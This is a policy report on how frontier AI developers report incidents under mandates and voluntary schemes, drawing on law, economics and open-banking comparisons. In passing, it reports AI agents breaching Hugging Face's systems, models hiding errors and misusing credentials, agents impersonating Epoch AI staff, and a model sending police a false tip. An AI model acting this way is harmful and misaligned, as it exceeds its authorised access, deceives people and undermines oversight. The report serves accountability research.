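# Mandatory and voluntary participation in frontier AI incident reporting and information sharing

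## What frontier AI developers report and share

A small number of companies train the most capable AI models and hold most of the information about how those models fail. Governments, rivals and the public often learn of a failure only when a company tells them, either because a law requires it or because the company chooses to. In July 2026, for example, the public learned of a security breach from the two companies involved. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced on July 16 in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure. It did not know which model was responsible. Within a week OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, said that its own models, including one it had not yet released, had caused the breach during a test, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).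 In August, a California official told a hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the state's AI law, the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported. The case raises the question of whether the law should have required a report or whether the companies' own disclosures were enough.

### What a frontier developer can see

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, though each law defines the term differently. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers anyone who has trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later rounds of training. The law puts heavier duties on a "large frontier developer", one whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Both definitions appear in the copy of *California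 SB 53* (2025) in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. The US federal government has been vaguer. One person who spoke to Axios for its *Scoop* (2026) on the White House's AI framework said the federal definition amounts to telling companies that they know when they are making a frontier model.

Frontier AI developers use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before any release, according to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. A failure in that period may leave no trace outside the company. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six more incidents. Kanchwala's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* notes that they arose in training and evaluation and involved unreleased models.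 In some of them, models hid errors or misused credentials. An outsider would probably not have found out about an error hidden in a training run.

Developers also hold the records that explain a failure. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), these include automated checks on a model's inputs and outputs, stored logs, the actions AI agents took, changes to their permissions, and notes of who approved which safeguard. The victim of an incident has much less information. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from its own systems and still could not tell whose model was involved. A week after OpenAI's announcement, its president was declining to answer journalists' questions while the company investigated, and neither firm had given the exact date of the attack, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI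 release more details* (2026).

Still, developers don't see everything that happens, so a scheme that takes reports only from them, whether mandatory or voluntary, will miss some incidents. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reported that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, lists independent researchers, breached companies and government evaluators alongside AI firms as sources from which the public learned of recent incidents.

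### Who receives the information, and for what

Information leaves a frontier developer by several routes, with different readers at the end of each.

A company can formally notify an authority of a specific event by sending an incident report. California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) runs an online portal for these reports, described on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Under SB 53, the form has fields for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. One purpose of reporting is emergency response, so a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also file reports. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so filing one does not by itself inform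 the public or other developers who might make the same mistake.

Developers also share information with each other. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body made up of Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed a voluntary agreement to exchange safety information. The agreement covers weaknesses in models (such as a way around a model's safeguards), threats from people trying to gain unauthorised access to models, and "capabilities of concern", such as an ability to help with biological weapons. Companies may use the information they receive only for safety and security. The Forum reports that the first year led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member firms, but its brief gives no figures for this claim, and outsiders have had trouble checking it. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious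 Incident Reporting Government Notifications* described the details of the agreement's implementation and use as unclear.

A third route is evaluation sharing, in which a developer gives outsiders the results of tests on a model or lets them run their own. Running their own tests lets outsiders look for problems the developer did not think of or did not care to find, instead of depending on the developer's choice of tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, has agreements with developers that let it run its own tests, so that officials can understand what new models mean for national security. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, with evaluators from several agencies, according to ExecutiveGov, a trade publication.

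Finally, companies publish safety frameworks, which set out how they will assess and limit the gravest risks. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish one and follow it. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, when it brings in outside assessors and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The law also forbids materially false statements about compliance, so critics and prosecutors can hold a company to account by comparing what it promised with what it did. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why.

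The leading companies were publishing such frameworks before any law required them to. California's legislature acknowledged this in SB 53 but still concluded that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". The basic argument for mandatory reporting is that good voluntary practice was uneven and the public had no way to insist on it.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), whose writers include Google DeepMind staff, proposes that developers share details of training methods and upcoming models only with governments, since rivals could profit from them. Information about risks, harms and protective measures would go to governments, other developers and independent experts. Developers would receive information only if they also contributed it, which gives each a reason to join and prevents free-riding.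 Kolt and colleagues concede that the boundary between the two kinds of information is blurry. For example, a technique that makes a model follow instructions reliably improves both its safety and its value as a product.

The purposes of incident reporting can also conflict. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) studied reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare, and concluded that a single system seldom serves both learning and accountability. A company will not volunteer its mistakes to an agency that may fine it for them. They suggest that pursuing both goals may require separate systems.

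Lawmakers can also use what developers report. Ziosi (2026) writes in *Trust but Verify*, a multi-author report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" because rules written too early may lock in bad policy, while delay leaves people exposed. On this view, California's SB 53 exists largely to produce evidence for later laws. But it can gather evidence only about incidents that meet its reporting threshold, and the best-documented AI breach of 2026 did not meet it.

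### Sharing, reporting and response

People often use the terms information sharing, incident reporting and incident response as if they were interchangeable. The clearest attempt to separate them is the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from May of that year, which compares them along these lines:

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
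|---|---|---|---|
| When | Continuously | After an event, within a set period | As soon as someone identifies the incident |
| Direction | Among all participants | Usually from company to authority | Varies with the case |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containing the damage and recovering |
| Who is involved | Developers, researchers, governments | Regulators and other oversight bodies | The company's own teams and those affected |

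One event can call for incident response, incident reporting and information sharing. Hugging Face responded to an attack by rebuilding the affected machines and replacing its credentials. It reported the attack to law enforcement and shared information by publishing an account of it, with advice for other companies that might face the same kind of attack.

The Forum's case for keeping these activities separate is based largely on how companies behave. If a remark in a sharing group can trigger a legal duty to report, lawyers will tell engineers to say less in the group. If a deadline assumes that the company already understands the cause of an incident, the authority will get guesses. And an authority without the staff to act on reports can only file them. These points are sensible whether or not one supports a mandate, but the Forum speaks for companies that a mandate would bind, so its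 advice that those companies should help define what is reportable deserves some caution.

The Forum's distinction between reporting and sharing only partly matches the distinction between mandatory and voluntary participation. Companies usually report because the law requires it, but the Forum notes that they can also report to a regulator voluntarily. A legislature could also require companies to share what they learn, and GovAI recommends that reporting regimes ensure lessons reach the rest of the industry.

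### Incidents and near misses

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm, or acted in a way that its developer did not authorise and that affected others. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. These definitions are workable, but no one is required to use them. Wei and Heim found no consensus on what "incident" means as of July 2025, and Sidhu and colleagues found that definitions were still inconsistent in 2026.

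Most of the disagreement is over whether events that caused no harm count as incidents. Wei and Heim count near misses as a kind of incident. So does the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, which accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event". Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) explain in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) reserves "AI incident" for events that led to harm and calls an event that could plausibly lead to harm an "AI hazard". In the slides for *AI incident response sketching problem space*, the US standards agency NIST instead proposed one category for attacks on AI systems and another for harm from an AI system's misuse or malfunction. Laws tend to define narrower categories with their own thresholds, and Sidhu and colleagues point out that the EU, California and New York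 statutes all leave the general term undefined.

Whether an event counts as an incident can depend on the definition used. In October 2026 AI agents probed the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and impersonated its staff during another company's evaluation. They reached no private data, according to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*. Under the OECD's definitions, this is probably a hazard. The AI Incident Database could list it as a near harm, and a definition that includes unauthorised actions affecting others might well make it an incident. There is also no agreed rule for whether to count the attack on Hugging Face, which about 700 agents joined, as one incident or many.

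Near misses matter to the argument over mandates because they warn of danger before anyone gets hurt. GovAI wants compulsory reporting to include them. The Frontier Model Forum would leave most of them to voluntary channels, arguing that a broad duty would bury the serious reports and make companies warier of sharing early signs of trouble. Sidhu and colleagues note that a wider duty burdens the authorities who must read the reports, but also that mature high-risk industries track near misses systematically, while AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. Both sides want near misses to come to light, but they disagree about whether companies will report them voluntarily. There is evidence on this from other industries.

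### Why open banking is a useful comparison

Open banking is the sharing of bank customers' data, with their consent, with other firms, such as budgeting apps and lenders. The data usually travel through an application programming interface (API), which lets one computer system request data from another. Like frontier AI developers, banks hold information that outsiders could put to good use, and they have commercial reasons to keep it to themselves. The United Kingdom ordered its largest banks to take part, Singapore published guidance and left the decision to the banks, and the United States for many years left sharing to private contracts between firms. Because these approaches ran at the same time, researchers can compare how many firms joined, how well the channels worked and how many customers used them, which nobody can yet do for AI. The analogy is limited because bank data flow routinely,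 at the request of a customer who wants something in return, whereas an incident report is occasional and may embarrass the company that files it.

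## What counts as mandatory, voluntary and covered

Britain ordered its largest banks to take part in open banking, so their participation was fairly plainly mandatory. Most AI schemes are harder to classify. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) calls reporting mandatory when regulations direct organisations to report certain incidents, and voluntary when authorities encourage reports without requiring them. That definition covers only the duty to report, but a law or an agreement can impose at least four other duties.

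### The duties inside a mandate

A company may have a duty to:

1. join the scheme at all
2. use a set format and timetable once it has joined
3. report particular kinds of event
4. be truthful and complete
5. let someone else check

A scheme can impose any of these without the rest. Members of the Frontier Model Forum signed its 2025 information-sharing agreement voluntarily, but the agreement restricts what they may do with the information they receive. US securities rules are mandatory for public companies. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that a public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and must describe its nature, scope, timing and likely impact. The same company may have no clear duty to disclose alarming behaviour that it finds while testing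 a model, if no data leaked and no investor or consumer was harmed.

Even voluntary disclosures often have to be truthful. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can pursue a company that misrepresents the safety of its AI systems. A developer with no duty to disclose an incident can therefore still break the law by publishing a misleading account of it.

A duty to report is easy to evade if nobody has specified what a complete report contains. According to Wei and Heim, when the US road safety regulator left it unclear which documents about safety defects carmakers had to hand over, manufacturers denied that defects existed and answered the regulator's questions in confusing language. One manufacturer later issued a voluntary recall for exactly the problems the regulator had identified.

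Lawmakers most often leave out the duty to check what is reported. US state AI laws require developers to report safety incidents but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence a company must keep, according to LaRoche's *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (2026). Officials may therefore have to take a report on trust. The European Union's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, has more power. By October 2026 it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about two incidents from that summer, after judging the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of press reports. Such power is unusual among the places examined in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), which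 host no frontier developer and include the EU, Japan, Brazil and Kenya. Almost every official body there that evaluates AI models lacks the power to act on what it finds.

### Forms of compulsion, from weakest to strongest

Each of these duties can be more or less binding on a company. The table ranks six forms of commitment common in AI by legal force.

| Form | Example | What usually backs it |
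|---|---|---|
| Unilateral promise | A safety framework that a developer publishes of its own accord | Reputation |
| Signed pledge | The accord between AI companies and President Trump, September 2026 | Reputation, and the goodwill of the other signatories |
| Membership agreement | The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement | The threat of exclusion from the group |
| Voluntary code that eases proof of legal compliance | The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | The legal duty behind the code |
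| Enforceable framework that the company writes itself | A safety framework under California's SB 53 | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| Statutory duty with penalties | The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents | Fines and orders from a regulator |

Arrangements in the lower rows can sound more binding than they are. Trump called the September accord "morally binding", but it is a nonbinding agreement that endorses outside auditors and various precautions, as Eastland reports in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (2026). Government provisions can also look like regulation without creating a legal obligation. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped have provisions in at least three of four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting, but only 22% of all the provisions are in binding law.

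A commitment can move up the table over time, as safety frameworks did in California. The ranking does not measure results. A membership agreement whose members need each other's information could well produce more information than an unenforced statute.

### Hard cases

Some arrangements combine a voluntary part with a compulsory one, and it helps to ask which duty is which.

Signing the EU Code of Practice is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models apply whether or not a developer signs. Signing is one way to show compliance with those duties.

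California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to have safety frameworks but lets them choose much of what those frameworks promise. Because the state can penalize a developer for missing its own targets, ambitious promises are legally riskier than modest ones, which gives developers a reason to promise less.

In October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had used government systems without authorisation, a White House task force told all AI companies that reporting incidents was "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, observed that the statement did not make clear what the penalties or enforcement would be, and its text cites no statute. Merken and Scarcella had found the month before that no federal law generally requires AI companies to disclose dangerous model behaviour. A demand without a statute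 or a penalty is not a mandate, though a company that wants government contracts might treat it as one. In November the task force urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for at least 12 months to encourage reports, which suggests it did not expect the demand to be enough.

In the last case, a company files a report that the law may not have required. OpenAI filed a serious incident report under the AI Act, but Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required it. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Until someone settles the question, nobody can say whether such a filing is compliance or voluntary disclosure, so researchers who count reports filed under a statute can't assume that the statute required all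 of them.

### Measuring coverage

Coverage is the share of relevant events about which usable information reaches those who need it. (Wei and Heim use the word differently, for the range of people from whom a scheme seeks reports.) An event can drop out at several stages on the way to a useful report:

- Participation: the share of relevant events that happen at developers taking part in the scheme.
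- Scope: the share of those events that the scheme's rules cover.
- Detection: the share of the covered events that the developer notices.
- Reporting: the share of the detected events that the developer reports.
- Usable content: the share of the reports that contain enough to act on or learn from.

Coverage is the product of the five:

coverage = participation × scope × detection × reporting × usable content

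The multiplication is exact as long as each share is taken only of the events that passed the previous stage. Participation therefore has to be measured by events, not companies. According to figures cited by Wei and Heim, only 23 of about 800 US railroads joined a confidential scheme for reporting close calls. That is under 3% of companies, but if those 23 ran most of the trains, most close calls could still have happened on participating railroads.

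Here are three imaginary schemes with invented numbers, leaving usable content aside for the moment.

| Scheme | Participation | Scope | Detection | Reporting | Share of events reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad voluntary scheme | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.108 |
| Universal duty, narrow threshold | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.045 |
| Universal duty, broad scope | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.36 |

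Out of 1,000 relevant events, the voluntary scheme yields 108 reports, the narrow duty 45 and the broad duty 360. The narrow duty binds every developer, and they report nine in ten of the covered events they detect. It still yields fewer than half as many reports as the voluntary scheme, even though developers accounting for two-fifths of events don't join that scheme and its members don't report most of the events they detect. A legal duty secures participation, and a credible penalty probably raises reporting too, but neither helps with events outside the duty's scope. With the other numbers unchanged, the narrow duty would yield more reports than the voluntary scheme only if it covered more than 24% of relevant events.

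A scope of 0.1 may even be too high for a law that covers only grave harm. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. Small choices of wording also affect what a law covers. Some US states exempted encrypted data from their breach-reporting rules, and companies then did not report breaches in which thieves had taken the encryption key along with the data.

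The first two rows have rough counterparts in the United States. A comparison that Schwab and colleagues draw on found that neither California's SB 53 nor the AI Act requires developers to report near misses or has a way to add up related incidents that each fall below the threshold. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes much broader voluntary practices that three federal agencies published in October 2026. These cover near misses and any "control incident", in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. Nobody yet has the numbers needed to tell whether California's narrow legal duty or the broader voluntary federal practices will bring in more information.

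Detection is 0.5 in all three rows, so no scheme in the table could capture more than 0.5 of events, even with perfect compliance. A duty to report known incidents does not by itself raise detection. It could conceivably lower it, because a company that only has to report what it notices may decide not to look very hard. An Anthropic model sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, and the company did not detect this until late September. Before then, no reporting law could have produced a report from Anthropic. A duty to monitor models and keep logs would address detection directly. If detection rose to 0.8, the broad duty would capture 0.576 of events instead of 0.36.

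Reporting rates can be high. A study estimated that the US aviation regulator's systems received reports of 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft, so at least 91% must have made it through each stage between the collision and the report. At least ten other sources supplemented the main reporting system, which is a reason to take reports from several kinds of people and not only from the company responsible.

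Counting only usable reports then lowers every total. Dixon and Frase found that voluntary reporting in American healthcare missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. A mandatory form with set fields would help with the second problem. But a mandate can also make reports worse, because a company that fears a lawsuit will tend to write as little as the form allows. In the worked example, the broad duty stays ahead of the voluntary scheme unless its reports are less than three-tenths as likely to be usable as voluntary ones.

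### What the formula leaves out

The five shares affect one another, although the formula treats them as if each could be set separately. In the table, reporting falls from 0.9 under the narrow duty to 0.8 under the broad one, on the assumption that companies comply less carefully when the law also covers trivial events. The real drop might be much bigger. If a broad duty also makes serious reports hard to find among trivial ones, as the Frontier Model Forum fears, usable content falls in effect even when every report is well written.

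The formula also doesn't account for timing, so a report that arrives after two months counts the same as one that arrives the next day. The Philadelphia police criticised a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting the false tip. The formula doesn't count reports from outsiders such as Hugging Face either.

Nobody can fill in the formula for a real AI scheme, because nobody knows how many relevant events occur. They may be common where people look for them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, recorded nineteen cases of agents taking unsanctioned action across ten evaluation runs, according to Schwab and colleagues. Without an estimate of the total, a rise in the number of reports could mean that companies have become more honest or that their models have become more dangerous.

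The formula's most serious omission is severity, since it gives a trivial event the same weight as a disaster. Suppose the 10% of events above the narrow threshold account for 90% of all the harm. Weighted by harm, the narrow duty's scope is 0.9 instead of 0.1, and its result rises from 0.045 to 0.405. The voluntary scheme stays at 0.108 if companies report severe and mild events at the same rate, and falls if they hold back the worst ones. The narrow duty therefore scores nearly four times as high even if companies report at equal rates, which is the best argument for a high reporting threshold. The argument is weaker if knowing about near misses would have allowed someone to prevent the severe events, because near misses do no harm and so add nothing to the weighted total.

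## Why developers disclose or stay silent

Whether a developer reports an incident voluntarily depends largely on the benefits and drawbacks of reporting for the developer. Economists have studied similar choices for decades, mostly in companies that know more about their products than their customers or investors do. Some of their models predict that companies will disclose too little, while others predict that companies will disclose nearly everything even when no law requires it.

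### The public-good argument

The argument that voluntary reporting yields too little has four steps:

1. Reporting an incident costs the developer something, such as staff time or bad publicity.
2. Most of the benefit goes to others. Rivals can fix the same weakness and the public is safer, but neither pays for the report.
3. A developer decides by comparing its own costs with its own benefits.
4. It therefore withholds some reports that would do more good than harm overall.

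In this invented example, one of six developers can report an incident. Reporting would do the developer 10 units of harm and bring it 4 units of benefit. It would also bring 3 units of benefit to each of the five rivals and 20 to the public. The developer would lose 6 units overall, so it stays silent if it considers only its own interests, even though reporting would produce a net gain of 4 + 15 + 20 − 10 = 29 for everyone together.

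The developers themselves would be better off if they all reported. If six developers each file one report, each loses 10 by reporting, gains 4 from its own report and 15 from the others, and ends up with 9. But a developer that stays silent while the other five report gets 15. Each developer gets 6 more by staying silent whatever the others do, so nobody reports and everybody gets nothing. Reports are what economists call a public good, something that benefits people whether or not they contributed to it, and markets tend to supply too little of such goods.

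An agreement among the developers would solve part of the problem. A developer acting alone files only reports that cost it less than 4. If all six agreed to maximise their joint profit, they would file any report costing less than 19, which is its combined value to them. A report also gives the public a benefit of 20, so for society as a whole it is worth filing at any cost below 39. Even with the agreement, the developers would not file a report that costs 25, because they do not receive the public's benefit.

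Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, found the same ranking in a fuller model. They studied industry alliances, similar to the Frontier Model Forum, that the US government had encouraged for sharing information about computer break-ins. In the model, two competing firms choose how much to spend on security and how much to share about their breaches, then set their prices. Firms share least when each decides alone, more when an alliance maximises their joint profit, and most when a planner maximises the combined welfare of firms and customers.

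Some of their results are encouraging for voluntary schemes. When one firm shares more, the other responds by sharing more and spending more on security, and the incentive to share is stronger in more competitive markets. But these results depend on one firm's sharing also making customers more willing to buy from the other. If sharing makes customers less willing to buy from the other firm, neither firm shares anything. The results also weaken when the cost of security rises with sales, because sharing then lowers a rival's costs and lets it cut its prices. The cost of monitoring an AI model probably does rise with use, so the weaker results may fit frontier developers better.

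A mandate would not necessarily be an improvement. *Forcing Firms to Talk* (Admati and Pfleiderer, 2000) models companies whose financial disclosures also help investors value other companies. In *Corporate Disclosure*, a Stanford Graduate School of Business summary of the work, Pfleiderer said, "I don't get paid for the benefit I'm creating for someone else." In the model, voluntary disclosure is often inefficient, but a legal minimum only sometimes helps. The right amount of disclosure can change sharply with small changes in its cost, so a uniform rule could be worse than none.

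In the example of the six developers, suppose a trivial incident also costs 10 to report but is worth only 6 to everyone combined. A duty to report both kinds of incident then gains 29 from each useful report and loses 4 on each trivial one. If it brings in eight trivial reports for every useful one, it does more harm than good, because the trivial reports lose 32 in total.

### When silence looks bad

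Two papers from 1981 showed that staying silent can hurt the party that withholds information, whereas in the public-good argument a developer loses nothing by it. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a seller of boxed apples who can stay silent about how many are in a box but can't lie. Buyers can see that a box holds up to 100 apples, and they know that the seller has counted them. If the seller says nothing, buyers should assume the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". By the same reasoning, they should assume that a seller who says "at least six" has exactly six. The seller therefore does best by stating the true number.

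The same reasoning applies to companies whose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 100. If no company disclosed, customers would assume a quality of 50, so every company above 50 would gain by disclosing. The silent companies would then average 25, so those above 25 would disclose too. The average would fall to 12.5, and the process would repeat until only the very worst had nothing to gain by disclosing. Economists call this unravelling. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who can withhold facts but not misstate them. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything withheld is unfavourable, and the salesman's best reply is to disclose everything.

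This is the strongest theoretical case for leaving disclosure to companies. Grossman's result holds even for a monopolist who will never see its customers again. If it held for frontier developers, a law against lying would be enough and a duty to report would add almost nothing. But it needs several conditions:

- Disclosure costs the company nothing.
- Outsiders can check what the company says.
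- Outsiders know that the company has the information.
- Outsiders draw the right conclusion from silence and act on it.

Even a modest disclosure cost stops the unravelling partway. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* describes a version from the 1980s in which this cost is fixed. Suppose it equals 10 points of quality. A company of quality T gets T − 10 if it discloses. If it and every worse company stay silent, customers value it at their average, T/2. These values are equal when T = 20, so companies below 20 stay silent.

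People also fail to draw the right conclusion from silence. Restaurant hygiene grades meet the other conditions well, since owners know their grades and can post them at almost no cost. Yet many restaurants did not post them until a law required it, and health outcomes then improved, according to research cited in *Disclosure Paternalism*. Similarly, mining companies were already reporting accidents in other filings, but their accident rates fell after they had to include the figures in their financial statements.

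AI incidents raise a further difficulty, because the people harmed may not be the developer's customers. The apple buyer loses money if the box is empty, so the buyer has good reason to be suspicious. But when an AI agent breaks into a stranger's computer system, the developer's customers may lose nothing and keep paying the same price. The developer then loses very little by staying silent, however suspicious the stranger is.

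### Companies that may have nothing to tell

The third condition, that outsiders know the company has the information, matters most for incidents. Milgrom acknowledged that his proof assumes a buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold news even when releasing it would not reduce their company's future earnings. He answered that outsiders can't tell a company hiding bad news from one with no news, and that a company with no news can't prove that it has none.

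Suppose again that quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and let u be the chance that a company does not know its own quality. Informed companies disclose if their quality is above some cut-off T. The silent companies are then a mixture:

- uninformed companies, a share u of the total, with average quality 50
- informed companies below the cut-off, a share (1 − u) × T/100, with average quality T/2

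Customers value a silent company at the average of this mixture. A company exactly at the cut-off must do equally well either way, so T equals that average:

T = [50u + (1 − u)T²/200] / [u + (1 − u)T/100]

Multiplying out and collecting terms gives (1 − u)T² + 200uT − 10,000u = 0. The positive solution simplifies to:

T = 100√u / (1 + √u)

If companies are informed half the time, u is 0.5 and the cut-off is about 41. If they are informed 90% of the time, it falls to about 24. Only when every company is certain to be informed does it reach zero, as in Grossman's case. The formula also gives the share of all companies in each position:

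| Chance of being informed | Cut-off | Disclose | Hide a bad result | Know nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41 | 29% | 21% | 50% |
| 90% | 24 | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| 99% | 9 | 90% | 9% | 1% |

When better monitoring raises a company's chance of being informed about its own product from 50% to 90%, disclosures more than double, but the share of all companies hiding a bad result hardly changes. A smaller proportion of informed companies stay silent, but there are many more informed companies. A duty to monitor AI models and keep logs would therefore help developers learn more about their models without necessarily reducing what they conceal, at least until monitoring is nearly universal.

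Audits work differently because they can show outsiders whether a company has something to disclose. *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, a later paper by Dye, finds in its model that the cut-off above which a company discloses its news falls steadily as investors become more likely to know whether the company has received information. An auditor could have this effect without publishing an incident, just by confirming that the developer's records contain one.

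Dye's argument also suggests that voluntary disclosure should work better for evaluations than for incidents. If a developer has promised to run a particular test before every release, everyone knows that a result exists, and a missing result looks bad. Incidents follow no schedule, so a developer that had none in a year looks the same from outside as one that hid three. Some developers also stay silent because they don't know that an incident occurred, as with the false tip that Anthropic's model sent to the Philadelphia police.

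### What a report can cost

A cost of 10 is plausible for writing up a minor fault, but reporting a serious incident could cost much more, mainly because of lawsuits, lost secrets and antitrust law.

A report can give a plaintiff evidence that the developer's model caused the harm. Kolt and colleagues list legal liability and damage to a company's reputation among the main obstacles to reporting. Suppose a report would also lead to 50 in damages. The developer's loss from reporting rises from 6 to 56. But the damages go to the victims, so the total gain to society is still 29, apart from legal fees. Liability can therefore make reporting far less attractive to the developer without reducing its value to society, and this effect is strongest for the most serious incidents. Lawmakers can respond with a safe harbour, a rule that limits the legal use of a report against the party that made it.

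Reports can also give away secrets, because incident logs may show how a model works or what an unreleased one can do. Developers also have to trust the recipient, and earlier schemes for sharing security information sometimes lost their participants' trust. Gal-Or and Ghose describe a security company that cut ties in 2003 with CERT, a government-sponsored centre for reporting internet security problems. The company claimed that CERT had passed the company's findings to third parties, including potential competitors. In another case, a hacker intercepted documents from CERT about a flaw in a Sun Microsystems product and posted the details to a public mailing list.

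Antitrust law affects sharing between developers more than reports to a government. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts condemn some agreements between competitors outright, such as price fixing, but weigh the benefits and harms of most others, probably including agreements to exchange incident reports. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the possibility of an antitrust case may deter developers from working together, even if they would win. Anthropic asked US regulators in 2024 for guidance on what safety coordination the law allows.

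Developers have had less antitrust guidance since December 2024, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors (Felstead, 2026, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*). Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may be why OpenAI and Anthropic used only models already on the market when they tested each other's models in 2025, though protecting trade secrets would explain the choice equally well. A 2015 federal law exempts sharing information about cybersecurity threats from antitrust law, but it is unclear whether the exemption covers AI safety research.

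The weight antitrust concerns deserve depends on what developers want to share. An agreement to pause development when a model shows dangerous capabilities looks like an agreement to restrict output, which antitrust law exists to prevent. A description of a past incident contains much less that could help companies fix prices. Still, there is some basis for worrying about collusion. In Gal-Or and Ghose's model, firms share partly because sharing softens price competition. Gal-Or and Ghose conclude that the law should let alliances coordinate on security but forbid them to coordinate on prices.

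### What a developer gains by reporting

Smith's lecture notes cite a 2020 study of company forecasts which found that managers announce bad news more often than standard models of voluntary disclosure can explain. One explanation is reputation, since investors may be more willing to believe a manager's good news next year if the manager admits to bad news today. Another is that investors may sue over news that comes too late, so the threat of a lawsuit can encourage disclosure as well as discourage it.

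A reputation for candour might help a frontier developer with governments, large customers and prospective staff. If that reputation is worth more than 6, the developer in the worked example will report voluntarily. But outsiders must be able to distinguish a candid developer from a lucky one. A company that reports five incidents may look more dangerous than a rival that had ten and reported none.

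Kolt and colleagues' reciprocity rule, under which only contributors receive information, changes the calculation more directly. If the other five developers report, a sixth that joins them ends up with 9, while one that stays out gets nothing instead of the 15 it would have gained by free riding. But if only one other developer is reporting, a newcomer loses a net 6 from its own report and receives 3, so joining leaves it worse off. It breaks even with two others and gains with three or more. The scheme can therefore be stable once it is running but never start, because no developer wants to go first. Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers commit together in advance and each put down a deposit, which they get back gradually if they take part in good faith.

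Reciprocity also does a poor job of preventing selective reporting. A member that shares routine incidents and withholds embarrassing ones will look like a full contributor, and other members can't exclude it for withholding incidents they don't know about. Gal-Or and Ghose observed that the security alliances of their day lacked well-designed incentives against free riding, and that firms might break their promise to share after joining.

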